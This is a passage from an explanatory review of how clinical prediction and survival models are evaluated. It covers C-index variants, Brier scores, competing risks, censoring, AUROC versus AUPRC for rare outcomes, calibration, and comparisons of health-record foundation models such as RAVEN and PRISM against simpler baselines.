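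**The time-dependent AUROC** at two years compares patients who have had a heart attack by then (patients 1 and 3) with those known not to have had one (patients 4, 5 and 6). It leaves out patient 2, whose status at two years is unknown. The weights compensate by counting patients 3 to 6 as 1/0.8, or 1.25, patients each. The resulting AUROC is 0.81.

**The Brier score** measures the size of the errors. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0:

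Brier score = (1/n) Σ wᵢ (outcomeᵢ − riskᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. At two years, patient 1 contributes (1 − 0.30)², or 0.49, patient 2 contributes nothing, and patient 3 contributes 1.25 × (1 − 0.20)², or 0.80. The total for all six patients is 1.384, and dividing by six gives a score of 0.231.

**The integrated Brier score** averages the Brier score over time. The scores at one, two and three years are 0.139, 0.231 and 0.270, and averaging them gives a rough value of 0.213. Software uses a much finer grid of times.

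The model's predicted two-year risks average 17.5%, well below the Kaplan-Meier estimate of 37.5% for this group. This miscalibration worsens the Brier score but doesn't affect the C-index. Predicting a risk of 37.5% for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.234, almost as good as the model's 0.231. Doubling all of the model's two-year risks would improve its Brier score to 0.164 but leave Harrell's C-index at 0.90, because the order of the patients wouldn't change.

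### Why follow-up changes the C-index

A model may be good at predicting who will fall ill soon but poor at predicting who will fall ill in ten years. Devlin, Gönen and Heller (2020), in *Measuring the temporal prognostic utility of a baseline risk score*, note that a single concordance figure for the whole follow-up period can hide this difference. Censoring worsens the problem for Harrell's C-index, because incomplete follow-up removes the late events.

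Suppose model X orders 80% of pairs correctly when the earlier event is in the first five years, but only 60% when it comes later. Model Y orders 74% correctly in both periods. If each period supplies half of the pairs, X scores 0.70 and Y scores 0.74. If three quarters of the later pairs are lost because patients leave, X's score rises to 0.76 while Y's stays at 0.74. A hospital with shorter follow-up would therefore choose X instead of Y.

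Uno, Cai and colleagues (2009) prove in *On The C-Statistics For Evaluating Overall Adequacy Of Risk Prediction Procedures* that, as a study grows, Harrell's C-index approaches a value that depends on the study's pattern of censoring. Their weighted version removes this dependence in large studies, provided that patients leave the study for reasons unrelated to their risk or characteristics.

The correction doesn't always matter. In 3,087 participants of the Framingham Heart Study, most of whom were under observation for 10 to 13 years, the weighted and unweighted figures were both around 0.75 and very similar at 8, 10 and 12 years. At 14 years, the weighted figure was markedly more uncertain. Follow-up in health records is much less regular than in Framingham, so whether to weight should matter more for health records.

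Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *The C-index Multiverse*, simulated this trade-off with data modelled on breast cancer patients. As censoring increased, the unweighted C-index moved further from its value under complete follow-up. The weighted version stayed closer on average but varied more between datasets.

### Ordering events is a different task from predicting risk

The C-index is also flawed for evaluating the predicted risk of an event by a fixed time. *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks* (Blanche, Kattan and Gerds, 2019) shows that a wrong model can get a higher C-index than the true risk. A score is "proper" in this sense if no prediction can score better than the true risk.

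In an example from Blanche and colleagues, every patient has a 63% chance of an event within one year, but patients with some values of a marker tend to have the event much earlier in the year than others. Predicting the true one-year risk for everyone gives a C-index of 0.50. A Cox model, the standard regression for survival data, gets 0.619 using the marker. Its C-index is higher because it orders events within the year, which is irrelevant to someone who wants only the risk by the end of the year. The time-dependent AUROC at one year is 0.50 for both, and Blanche and colleagues prove that a wrong model can never score higher on this measure than the true risk.

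The C-index is safe to use if the order of patients' hazards stays the same over time, as the Cox model assumes. Nobody can fully verify this for real patients, and it seems unlikely over long periods. For example, a patient just out of surgery may have a higher hazard than another patient this month but a lower one next year.

The two scores can also differ a lot in less extreme cases. For a Cox model of five-year risk in patients with liver disease, Blanche and colleagues report a weighted AUROC of 0.89 at five years and a weighted C-index of 0.77 over the full 13 years of follow-up. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who saw them in two separate papers could easily conclude that one paper's model was far better.

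Antolini's C-index is also improper, because an incorrect survival curve can score higher than the true one. *A Proper Concordance Index for Time-Varying Risk* (2022) proposes a modified version that compares patients' hazards at the time of the event and is proper under certain conditions. Few evaluations use it so far.

### One model, first and last

Sierra and colleagues also tested five survival models on 1,937 patients with breast cancer, 1,125 of whom died during follow-up. The table shows two of their scores for the same predictions:

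| Model | Weighted C-index, first 10 years | Antolini's C-index |
|---|---|---|
| Cox regression | 0.635 | 0.632 |
| Random survival forest | 0.640 | 0.659 |
| Cox-Time | 0.641 | 0.649 |
| DeepSurv | 0.640 | 0.634 |
| DeepHit | 0.591 | 0.660 |

DeepHit ranks last in the middle column by a large margin. It ranks first in the right-hand column, but its lead there is negligible because each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.025. The rankings probably differ because DeepHit's training directly rewards the kind of ordering that Antolini's C-index measures. Its predicted curves were also bunched closely together, which suggests poor calibration.

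Jing and colleagues added DeepHit to every pretrained model as the survival model and reported a time-dependent C-index. This setup gave every model the same advantage, so the comparison between them is fair, but their ranking might change with another survival model or another score.

Programs meant to compute the same C-index can also give different results. Some give half credit when two patients have the same predicted risk, and others give none. This made little difference for the breast cancer data, which had few ties, but rollout models often give most low-risk patients a risk of exactly zero. A model that gave every patient zero would score 0.5 under the first rule and 0 under the second. The Python package pysurvival reports the larger of C and 1 − C, so a model that ranks patients worse than chance, with a C-index of 0.30, would be reported as scoring 0.70.

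Sierra and colleagues conclude that researchers who report a C-index must also state which version they used, the software, the cut-off time and how they turned each survival curve into a single risk.

### The case against the C-index, and its defence

Lillelund and colleagues go further, arguing that researchers should stop treating the C-index as the main measure of success. They reviewed 92 papers on survival models from 2023 to 2025 and found Harrell's version of the C-index in 62. By their count, about 72% of the papers used scores that didn't fully match their stated aims or the way they handled censoring.

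That figure includes papers they judged "partially" correct, among them the MOTOR paper by Steinberg and colleagues, which reported two forms of C-index, a Brier score and a calibration test. Lillelund and colleagues object that a model built to predict the time to an event should also be tested on how many days or months its predictions are off. A model that predicted every event at twice the true time would still have a perfect C-index.

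The principle is sound, but the objection seems a little harsh in MOTOR's case. For most diseases, the predicted survival curve never falls to 50% within the period studied, so there is no median time to compare with the actual event time. A patient with a 6% risk over two years, for example, has no useful predicted date. Checking the risk at one, two and five years is more practical, and Lillelund and colleagues themselves note that kidney doctors usually act on a two-year or five-year risk.

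*CHIMERA Challenge* (2026), a competition on predicting the return of prostate cancer, uses the C-index because it handles patients with different lengths of follow-up and works with any kind of risk score. RAVEN's output, for example, ranks patients but isn't a probability, so a Brier score would make little sense before recalibration. The organisers also acknowledge that the C-index doesn't test calibration and that, with about 70% of patients censored in such cohorts, few pairs are informative.

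Lillelund and colleagues discuss a further defence, that comparisons between models remain valid because censoring affects all models on a dataset alike. This can fail, as it did for models X and Y, whose ranking reversed because they made their mistakes at different times. The defence is stronger when the models are similar and the gap between their scores is large.

Some critics think the C-index can also be too harsh. It gives the same weight to a pair of patients with predicted risks of 10.0% and 10.1% as to a pair with 2% and 40%. *Smooth Concordance Metrics for Survival Models* (2026) argues that this often understates how useful a model is, since many of the model's errors involve patients with nearly equal risks. The paper proposes reporting concordance across different sizes of risk gap.

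The C-index remains reasonable for ranking patients, for instance to decide whom to invite first for screening. For two-year risk, the weighted AUROC at two years measures ranking better, and a Brier score is also needed if doctors will act on the predicted percentage.

### When death comes first

In a yes/no benchmark, it is correct to label a woman who died without dementia as a "no", because death is a competing event, but the same label would be a guess for a woman who moved away. Evaluators can tell these cases apart only if they know who died, and hospital records often miss deaths at home.

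Consider a group of 85-year-olds with a dementia hazard of 0.05 per year and a hazard of death without dementia of 0.15 per year. If an analyst treats deaths as censoring, the five-year risk of dementia is

1 − exp(−0.05 × 5) = 22.1%

The cumulative incidence, which takes those deaths into account, is

(0.05 / 0.20) × (1 − exp(−0.20 × 5)) = 15.8%

Over ten years, the gap widens, with figures of 39.3% and 21.6%. In 65-year-olds with hazards of 0.005 and 0.01, the five-year figures are almost the same, at 2.5% and 2.4%. A benchmark made up mostly of younger patients could therefore miss an error that is serious for the oldest.

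Ignoring death can also change how patients rank by risk. Suppose a frail man of 90 has an annual dementia hazard of 0.06 and an annual death hazard of 0.40, while a healthy woman of 75 has 0.03 for each. Treating death as censoring gives a five-year dementia risk of 25.9% for him and 13.9% for her. The cumulative incidences, which account for death as a competing event, are 11.7% for him and 13.0% for her, so she is slightly more likely to receive the diagnosis.

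The score has to use the same definition as the prediction. If the man dies in year two and the woman develops dementia in year four, an ordinary C-index drops the pair because his record ended first. A version for competing events keeps the pair, because he can no longer develop dementia, and counts it as correctly ranked if the model gave her the higher risk. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) sets out such versions of the C-index, Antolini's index and the time-dependent AUROC. It also warns that the C-index's known faults carry over to them.

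Treating deaths as censoring is valid when estimating the dementia hazard itself. The error comes from converting that hazard into a risk without including the hazard of death. A model such as MOTOR could in principle avoid this error by predicting both hazards and combining them, as in the second formula above.

### When patients leave because of their health

The weights above all rely on an assumption about why patients leave. Lillelund and colleagues distinguish three situations. Censoring is random if leaving has nothing to do with the outcome, for example because the study ended. It is independent, given the recorded data, if patients with the same characteristics are equally likely to have the outcome whether they leave or stay. Weights based on the risk group worked for the group of 200 patients because censoring there was independent in this sense. Censoring is dependent, or informative,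 if leaving is related to the outcome in ways that the recorded data don't explain.

For example, a patient whose memory is failing may move in with her daughter in another city before any doctor has recorded a problem. Her record looks like those of the healthy patients who stayed, so weights based on it cannot distinguish her from them.

Benchmarks can also create informative censoring by how they define the end of a record. In pretraining, Jing and colleagues treat a patient's last recorded event as the end of observation. Healthy people produce few records, but a heart attack produces one. Suppose 100 people would all go to the same hospital if they had a heart attack, and ten have one after a year. Of the other 90, half have no reason to return, so their observation ends immediately. That leaves 55 people under observation when the heart attacks occur, and the Kaplan-Meier estimate of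 risk is 10 in 55, or 18%, although the true risk is 10%. Treating everyone as under observation until the database closes would give the right answer here but count people who had moved away as healthy.

Lillelund and colleagues used simulated patients, whose true event times they knew, to see what dependent censoring does to the scores. They trained the same type of Cox model under different censoring patterns and averaged the results over 100 runs:

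| Censoring | True C-index | True integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.634 | 0.090 |
| Dependent, weak | 0.628 | 0.132 |
| Dependent, moderate | 0.618 | 0.199 |
| Dependent, strong | 0.609 | 0.245 |

The model's ranking became only slightly worse, but its predicted probabilities became much worse. An evaluator without the true event times could miss this, because the usual estimates of both scores grew more biased as the dependence increased. In some cases the estimated scores improved while the model got worse.

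No standard score solves the problem. Some newer scores model the link between leaving and falling ill, but they require an assumption about the form of that link that the data can't confirm. A simpler precaution is to calculate how much the estimated risk could vary depending on what happened to the patients who left. In the earlier example, 51 of the high-risk patients left, and the benchmark recorded 31 heart attacks among 200 people. The two-year risk was 15.5% if none of those who left had a heart attack, and 41% if all of them did. This range shows how much a single estimate depends on the assumption about those patients.

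### How the score changes the ranking of foundation models

*Adaptation Interfaces for In-Context Tabular Foundation Models in Time-to-Event Prediction* (Pham, Cotugno and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these choices matter across many datasets. A tabular foundation model learns from large numbers of tables, often synthetic ones, and then makes predictions for a new table after receiving some of its rows as labelled examples. The results don't transfer directly to models such as MOTOR, because a tabular model takes one row per patient instead of a dated record, but getting a survival curve out of a general pretrained model is a similar problem in both cases.

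The team kept three pretrained models fixed and adapted them to survival data in three ways. The zero-shot method asks the model a separate yes/no question for each date. Classification fine-tuning trains a new output layer on the same questions. The third method trains a survival head, either Cox, DeepHit or MTLR, a model that divides time into intervals. Pham and colleagues then ranked all of these against conventional survival models on 74 datasets, using Antolini's C-index and the integrated Brier score:

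| Dataset size | Strong by Antolini's C-index | Strong by integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 patients (40 datasets) | Random survival forest, zero-shot TabPFN | Random survival forest |
| 500 to 3,999 (25 datasets) | MTLR and DeepHit heads | Cox heads |
| 4,000 or more (9 datasets) | Cox heads | Cox heads |

On medium-sized datasets, a team could prefer DeepHit if it reported only the C-index but would choose Cox if it reported only the Brier score. DeepHit again did relatively better on the C-index, which resembles its training objective. The Brier score here also uses weights to handle censoring, whereas Antolini's C-index doesn't.

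The weak Brier scores of classification fine-tuning may have a similar explanation. For each date, its training data exclude patients who had already left follow-up but keep everyone who had the event. The same selection inflated the event rate when the benchmark dropped low-risk patients. The team also kept at most one negative example for every two positive ones. Unless corrected, both steps would tend to raise predicted risks, while doing less harm to the ranking.

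The comparison somewhat favours the conventional models, because their settings were tuned on each dataset while the foundation models used fixed settings. Average ranks also don't show whether the gaps between methods were large enough to matter to a doctor. The order changed again on four datasets with competing events. Among the adapted models, separate MTLR heads for each type of event did best and Cox heads were generally weaker, but four datasets are too few to rank the methods reliably.

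## Rare outcomes: ranking, precision and calibration

A clinic that acts on a model's alerts needs to know what fraction of them will be right. If the outcome is rare, nearly all the alerts can be wrong even when the model ranks patients well.

### Why most alerts can be false

The AUROC takes no account of how many patients have the outcome and how many don't. Suppose a model flags 80% of the people who will develop a disease and 5% of the people who won't. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, the AUROC is about 0.96. Among 100,000 people, the alerts would look like this:

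| Prevalence | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

Precision, which doctors usually call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome:

precision = sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The model separates future patients from healthy people equally well in all three rows. In the last row, healthy people outnumber future patients by 999 to 1, so 5% of the healthy people is a far larger group than 80% of the future patients.

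### RAVEN's alerts

Gao and colleagues report what would happen if a hospital reviewed only the prediction windows with RAVEN's highest scores. For pancreatic cancer within five years, about 150 of every 100,000 windows are positive. Flagging the top 1% produces 1,000 alerts with a precision of 0.86%, so about 9 are correct and 991 are false. About 140 positive windows go unflagged.

This is still nearly six times better than choosing windows at random, which would find one or two cases. But the estimate is imprecise, because the top 1% of the 55,363 test windows was about 550 windows, of which around five were positive. One case more or fewer would change the precision by about a fifth.

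Precision looks much better for heart failure. Of the 100 windows with the highest two-year scores, 27 (95% confidence interval 16 to 38) were followed by a first diagnosis, compared with a base rate of 1.1%. One patient can supply several windows, so these 100 may represent fewer than 100 people. Precision falls as the list gets longer, to 14% for the top 1% of windows and 8% for the top 5%. The top 5% contains 37% of the positive windows.

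The next table shows five of RAVEN's two-year tasks, with the top 1% of windows flagged in each:

| Disease | AUROC | Prevalence | Precision | False alerts per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 0.910 | 0.32% | 3.1% | 31 |
| Heart failure | 0.857 | 1.09% | 13.6% | 6 |
| Dementia | 0.789 | 0.75% | 6.9% | 13 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.693 | 0.05% | 0.25% | 400 |
| COPD | 0.691 | 2.19% | 10.2% | 9 |

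Pancreatic cancer and COPD have almost the same AUROC, but a doctor would see 400 false alerts for each correct one with pancreatic cancer and 9 with COPD. Prostate cancer has the highest AUROC in the table but the second-lowest precision. Part of its high AUROC comes from ranking women below men.

### AUPRC and prevalence

These precision figures depend on how many windows the hospital reviews. The AUPRC summarises precision across all list lengths. To calculate it, an evaluator lowers the alert threshold step by step, plots precision against sensitivity, and measures the area under the curve.

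Software often calculates a closely related measure called average precision. It goes down the ranked list, records the precision so far at each patient who has the outcome, and averages these values. In the first section's example of five patients, A and C had heart attacks and B ranked between them. Precision is 1/1 at A and 2/3 at C, so average precision is 0.83, which happens to equal the AUROC. Now replace each of the three healthy patients with ten people who have the same predicted risk. C drops from third place to twelfth, precision at C falls to 2/12, and average precision falls to 0.58. The AUROC is still 0.83, because C still ranks above two thirds of the healthy people.

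A model that guesses at random has an expected AUPRC roughly equal to the outcome's prevalence, compared with 0.5 for the AUROC. An AUPRC of 0.04 would therefore be about chance level if 4% of patients had the outcome, but about 40 times the chance level if 0.1% did.

Two models with the same AUROC can have very different AUPRCs. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tested ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. Its AUROC was 0.91 and its AUPRC was 0.89. RAVEN's AUROC for prostate cancer at two years was also 0.91, but its AUPRC was 0.022. Nearly half of the women in the ADNEX test had cancer, while only 0.32% of RAVEN's windows were positive for prostate cancer.

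AUPRC can improve while the ranking gets worse. For knee osteoarthritis, RAVEN's AUPRC rose from 0.057 at two years to 0.200 at five, but its AUROC fell from 0.726 to 0.697. Prevalence also rose, from 2.4% to 10.5%. Someone who looked only at the AUPRC might conclude that RAVEN predicts this disease better over the longer period.

The same problem affects comparisons between hospitals. If one hospital has older patients or uses a looser case definition, more of its patients count as cases, and an equally good model gets a higher AUPRC there. Dividing the AUPRC by the prevalence doesn't fully solve this, because a perfect model would score 2 if half the patients had the outcome and 2,000 if one in 2,000 did. The AUPRC is safest for comparing models on the same patients with the same outcome labels.

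### The dispute over rare outcomes

Many papers nevertheless treat the AUPRC as the better measure when an outcome is rare. *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites a 2015 paper by Saito and Rehmsmeier for the view that the AUPRC is more informative when classes are severely imbalanced, and warns that abundant negatives can dominate the AUROC. *BiPETE* (2025), which presents a health-record model for alcohol and substance use disorders, reports both measures but recommends the AUPRC for rare diseases where missing a case has serious consequences.

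McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general claim. They used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it.

Their main argument is mathematical. For each patient with the outcome, take her score t as the alert threshold and calculate the false-positive rate, FPR(t), which is the share of healthy patients above it. Averaging over all patients with the outcome gives

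AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all patients above t]

The extra division gives mistakes near the top of the list more weight, because few patients are above t there. Suppose two of 1,000 patients have the outcome, and the model ranks them 2nd and 102nd. Average precision rises by 0.25 if the first moves up one place, but by 0.0001 if the second does. Either move raises the AUROC by 0.0005.

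McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the outcome is. A cancer screening programme that must miss as few cases as possible should care about patients with cancer who are ranked near the bottom, and the AUPRC gives them almost no weight. *BiPETE* recommends the AUPRC for a situation close to this one. McDermott and colleagues think it suits problems such as choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests, where false positives are costly and nobody needs to find every good candidate.

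They also argue that the AUPRC can favour groups of patients in which the disease is more common, since those patients fill the top of the list. In a simulation of two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, they repeatedly chose the best of 15 random changes to the ranking. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group.

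The evidence from real data is weaker. The team trained models on four public datasets and compared groups by sex and by race. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, and the AUPRC's bias toward the higher-prevalence group grew with the difference in prevalence. The correlation was 0.905, but it comes from only eight comparisons. The mathematical proof also assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated in the lower-prevalence group and that prevalence in that group approaches zero.

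Van Calster and colleagues agree, writing that "There are no grounds to call AUROC misleading." They object that the AUPRC gives no direct credit for true negatives. True negatives matter in medicine because they are healthy people who avoid an unnecessary test or operation.

Supporters of the AUPRC still have a reasonable point about false alarms. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the AUROC for tasks that must limit the share of false detections, because even a small false-positive rate can produce many of them. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) also notes that the AUROC doesn't reflect absolute numbers of errors. RAVEN's 400 false alerts for each correct one illustrate the problem. McDermott and colleagues accept that a high AUROC can mislead readers, but they treat this as separate from the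 question of which of two models is better.

The AUROC seems a better default than the AUPRC for comparing foundation models across many diseases when no particular use is in mind. For a hospital that can review 1% of its patients, precision and sensitivity at 1% are more directly relevant than the AUPRC, which also averages over thresholds the hospital would never use.

Neither area includes the cost of a false alarm. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend a measure such as net benefit, which subtracts a penalty for each one:

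net benefit = true positives − false positives × threshold / (1 − threshold)

Studies usually divide net benefit by the number of patients. The threshold is the risk at which treating a patient becomes worthwhile. For ADNEX, doctors often use 10% as the threshold for more extensive surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one.

Suppose a clinic applied the same trade-off to 1,000 RAVEN alerts. For heart failure at two years, 136 correct and 864 false alerts give a net benefit of 136 − 864/9, or 40. For pancreatic cancer at five years, 9 correct and 991 false alerts give a net benefit of about −101, so acting on the alerts would do more harm than good. If the follow-up test were harmless, the clinic might accept 199 false alerts per case, and the pancreatic cancer alerts would have a net benefit of about 4.

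### Balanced test sets

Some benchmarks test on equal numbers of patients with and without a rare outcome, so the outcome is much more common in the test set than in practice. This balancing hardly affects AUROC on average, because AUROC is based on comparing one random patient from each group, but balancing can greatly increase precision.

Suppose a model flags 80% of cases and 20% of controls. In a balanced test set, 80% of its alerts are correct, but in a population where 1% have the outcome, only 4% of its alerts are correct.

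Shafiq, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis*, provide a real example. Their model, PRISM, combines emergency-department records with heart tracings and makes 1,443 yes/no predictions. For each task, the team kept every positive case in the test data and drew an equal number of negatives. It later dropped the records of 83 hospital visits without usable heart tracings, so the final test set is only approximately balanced. The team then recalculated average precision for the prevalence in the original population:

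| Tasks | AUROC | Average precision, sampled test set | Average precision, true prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,428 diagnoses | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| 6 types of deterioration | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| 2 intensive-care admissions | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 7 mortality outcomes | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.55 |

Shafiq and colleagues report average precision for diagnoses with and without a correction for negative sampling. The correction weights each sampled negative by the number of negatives it represents, which lowers average precision from 0.85 to 0.34 without any change in the model. They state that only the corrected figure is clinically interpretable. A reader who compared the uncorrected 0.85 with RAVEN's AUPRC of 0.04 would learn little about which model is better.

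Balanced sampling also discards most of the healthy patients, which makes the results less certain. One of PRISM's mortality tasks has 18 test records and an AUROC of 1.000, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.000 to 1.000. The interval has no width because it comes from resampling the same 18 records, in which every case ranked above every control. A model that ranked 10% of healthy patients above all of the cases and the rest below them would have a true AUROC of 0.90, but with nine controls it would still have a 39% chance of a perfect score.

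Predicted risks from a balanced test set are also hard to use. A risk of 80% that is correct in such a set corresponds to about 4% in a population with 1% prevalence. Shafiq and colleagues did not adjust their calibration figures for prevalence, and they warn that the figures don't describe how PRISM would perform among ordinary emergency patients.

### Averages across diseases

Benchmarks often summarise performance on many diseases with a single average. Gao and colleagues compare RAVEN, used zero-shot, with a masked model of the BERT type that they pretrained on the same records and then fine-tuned for each disease and horizon. The two-year results are:

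| Disease | Positive windows | AUROC, RAVEN | AUROC, BERT | AUPRC, RAVEN | AUPRC, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee osteoarthritis | 5,808 | 0.726 | 0.744 | 0.057 | 0.064 |
| COPD | 5,255 | 0.691 | 0.704 | 0.052 | 0.055 |
| Heart failure | 2,874 | 0.857 | 0.862 | 0.078 | 0.085 |
| Heart attack | 2,270 | 0.793 | 0.818 | 0.031 | 0.049 |
| Dementia | 2,021 | 0.789 | 0.731 | 0.037 | 0.050 |
| Prostate cancer | 887 | 0.910 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.021 |
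| Pancreatic cancer | 143 | 0.693 | 0.607 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Average | | 0.780 | 0.767 | 0.040 | 0.046 |

RAVEN has the higher average AUROC, but BERT scores higher on four of the seven diseases, the four most common. Nearly all of RAVEN's average lead comes from pancreatic cancer, the rarest. Across the other six diseases, both models average 0.794.

Leaving out dementia instead would reduce RAVEN's lead from 0.013 to 0.005. The reported confidence interval for BERT on dementia, 0.729 to 0.733, is much narrower than RAVEN's on the same test, 0.775 to 0.801. This is hard to explain if the team calculated both in the same way, so the size of the dementia gap needs checking.

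The pancreatic cancer result is based on 143 positive windows from 103 patients, but it has the same weight in the average AUROC as the knee osteoarthritis result, which is based on 5,808. The five-year AUROC for pancreatic cancer also varied from 0.617 to 0.698 across four versions of RAVEN that differed in how they down-weighted repeated codes. A change of that size in one disease moves the seven-disease average by 0.012, about as much as RAVEN's two-year lead.

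The average AUPRC has the opposite weakness, because common diseases dominate it. If RAVEN doubled its AUPRC for pancreatic cancer from 0.002 to 0.004, its average would rise by only 0.0003. BERT leads on AUPRC for five diseases, including dementia, for which RAVEN has a much higher AUROC. BERT probably ranks dementia patients better at the very top of the list, and RAVEN better further down.

At five years, BERT has the higher average AUROC (0.757 against 0.752 for RAVEN) and AUPRC (0.136 against 0.116). Overall, the two models have similar AUROCs, and BERT is somewhat better among the patients ranked at highest risk. This is still a good result for RAVEN, which used no labelled examples. BERT had to learn each disease from labelled patients, and its score for pancreatic cancer at two years may be low because so few of them had the disease.

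How tasks are grouped can affect the results even more than the choice of diseases. Shafiq and colleagues average PRISM's results within each of the four groups of tasks and then average the groups, which gives an AUROC of 0.909 and a corrected average precision of 0.550. Averaging over all 1,443 tasks gives 0.863 and 0.343. They chose the first method so that 1,428 diagnoses wouldn't outweigh the 15 outcomes with the most serious consequences. That reason is sensible, but the method gives two intensive-care tasks as much weight in the headline figures as all the diagnoses together.

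### Calibration and the Brier skill score

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed frequencies. For example, about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk should have the outcome. Neither the AUROC nor the AUPRC measures calibration, because both depend only on how the model ranks patients.

The simplest check of calibration compares the average predicted risk with the overall frequency of the outcome. A stricter check, the calibration plot, groups patients by predicted risk and shows the observed frequency in each group. The expected calibration error summarizes the plot as one number, the average gap between predicted and observed risk across the groups, weighted by group size.

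For rare outcomes, calibration error can be tiny even if the predictions are useless. A model that predicted a two-year pancreatic cancer risk of zero for every patient would have an error of only 0.0005, because 0.05% of windows are positive. Predicting 0.05% for every patient would reduce the error to zero, but the predictions still wouldn't distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

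The ordinary Brier score, which averages the squared errors of the predictions, is also close to zero for rare outcomes. The Brier skill score makes it easier to interpret by comparing it with a simple alternative:

Brier skill score = 1 − (model's Brier score / Brier score from predicting the prevalence for everyone)

A perfect model has a Brier skill score of 1. A model that does no better than predicting the average risk for everyone scores 0, and one that does worse has a negative score. For heart failure at two years, predicting the prevalence of 1.09% for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.0108. RAVEN's Brier score was 0.0110, so its skill score was about −0.02.

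RAVEN's original skill scores were negative for all seven diseases at both horizons, averaging −0.152 at two years and −0.074 at five. The two-year average is again misleading, because about nine tenths of it comes from prostate cancer. RAVEN's squared error for that disease was roughly twice that of predicting the prevalence for every patient.

The errors also went in different directions. For dementia, RAVEN's Brier score and calibration error were both 0.0075, the same as the prevalence. Predicting zero for everyone would give the same values, so RAVEN's dementia scores must have been close to zero for almost everyone. For prostate cancer, many scores must have been far too high, because predicting zero for everyone would have halved the Brier score. One likely cause is that the team sums the log-odds of a disease's codes, so having many unlikely codes in the definition can alone make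 the final risk tiny. The dementia definition has dozens of codes, compared with three for prostate cancer.

### Recalibration needs local outcomes

Platt scaling can correct much of this error. It fits a curve that converts a model's score s into a new risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × s)))

The number a moves all the risks up or down, and b spreads them out or pulls them together. Suppose s is the log-odds of the original predicted risk, and the model predicts twice the true odds for every patient. The fitted curve would have b = 1 and a = −0.69, and it would lower a risk of 20% to 11% and a risk of 5% to 2.6%. As long as b is positive, the patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

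Gao and colleagues fitted a curve for each disease and horizon on the validation patients and applied it to the test patients:

| Average over seven diseases | Original scores | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, two years | 0.0132 | 0.00085 |
| Calibration error, five years | 0.0452 | 0.00318 |
| Brier skill score, two years | −0.152 | 0.015 |
| Brier skill score, five years | −0.074 | 0.038 |

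Recalibration reduced the average calibration error at two years by about 94%. The error before recalibration was worse than it looks, since predicting zero for everyone would have given an average error of 0.0109. The skill score improved less. After recalibration, RAVEN's squared error was about 1.5% lower at two years, and 3.8% lower at five, than if it had predicted the prevalence for everyone. Low skill scores are common for rare outcomes, because even among high-risk patients, most never develop the disease.

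The team also tried isotonic regression, which fits a series of steps instead of a smooth curve. It reduced the calibration error about as well, but it gives patients on the same step the same risk, and these ties lowered the AUROC for dementia.

RAVEN can rank patients without labelled examples, but reliable risk estimates require them. Platt scaling estimates a and b from patients whose outcomes are known, and NYU Langone had 193,236 patients in its validation group. Another hospital would need labelled data from its own patients, because its disease rates, coding habits and length of follow-up may differ. If heart failure were half as common there, risk estimates that were correct at NYU Langone could be about twice as high as they should be.

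Rare outcomes provide few positive labels. In the five-year pancreatic cancer task, only 39 patients in the test group developed the disease, and the validation group was about the same size. A smaller hospital might have two or three such patients, far too few to fit a curve.

Recalibration doesn't remove RAVEN's one-year gap, so a corrected two-year risk estimate still covers only the second year. The team also fits each horizon separately, so a patient's corrected risk can still be lower at a longer horizon than at a shorter one.

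## Foundation models against simpler models on disease and hospital tasks

The best foundation models rank patients better than simpler models do on most disease and hospital tasks, usually by a few hundredths of AUROC. The gap depends on how many labelled patients are available and which simpler model the researchers chose for comparison.

### Three early Stanford studies

EHRSHOT, the Stanford benchmark that Wornow, Thapa and colleagues released in 2023, provides a common set of tasks and a pretrained model, CLMBR-T-Base. It mainly tests models fitted to each task on very few labelled patients, because a model that does well with so few must have learned most of what it uses during pretraining. CLMBR-T-Base ranked at or near the top on many groups of tasks.

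Its lead has not held against stronger models. In tests by Hegselmann and colleagues, a count-based model slightly outperformed it when all the training data was used. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) then compared three approaches on eight of the tasks. The first sorted diagnoses and drugs into 388 broad categories, such as ischaemic heart diseases, and counted each category's entries in the past year and in all earlier years. Each patient was therefore represented by 776 numbers, with no laboratory results. These counts were given to LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones (boosted trees), and to TabPFN, the tabular foundation model. The second approach gave CLMBR's representations to the same two classifiers. In the third, one language model summarised the record and another classified the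 summary.

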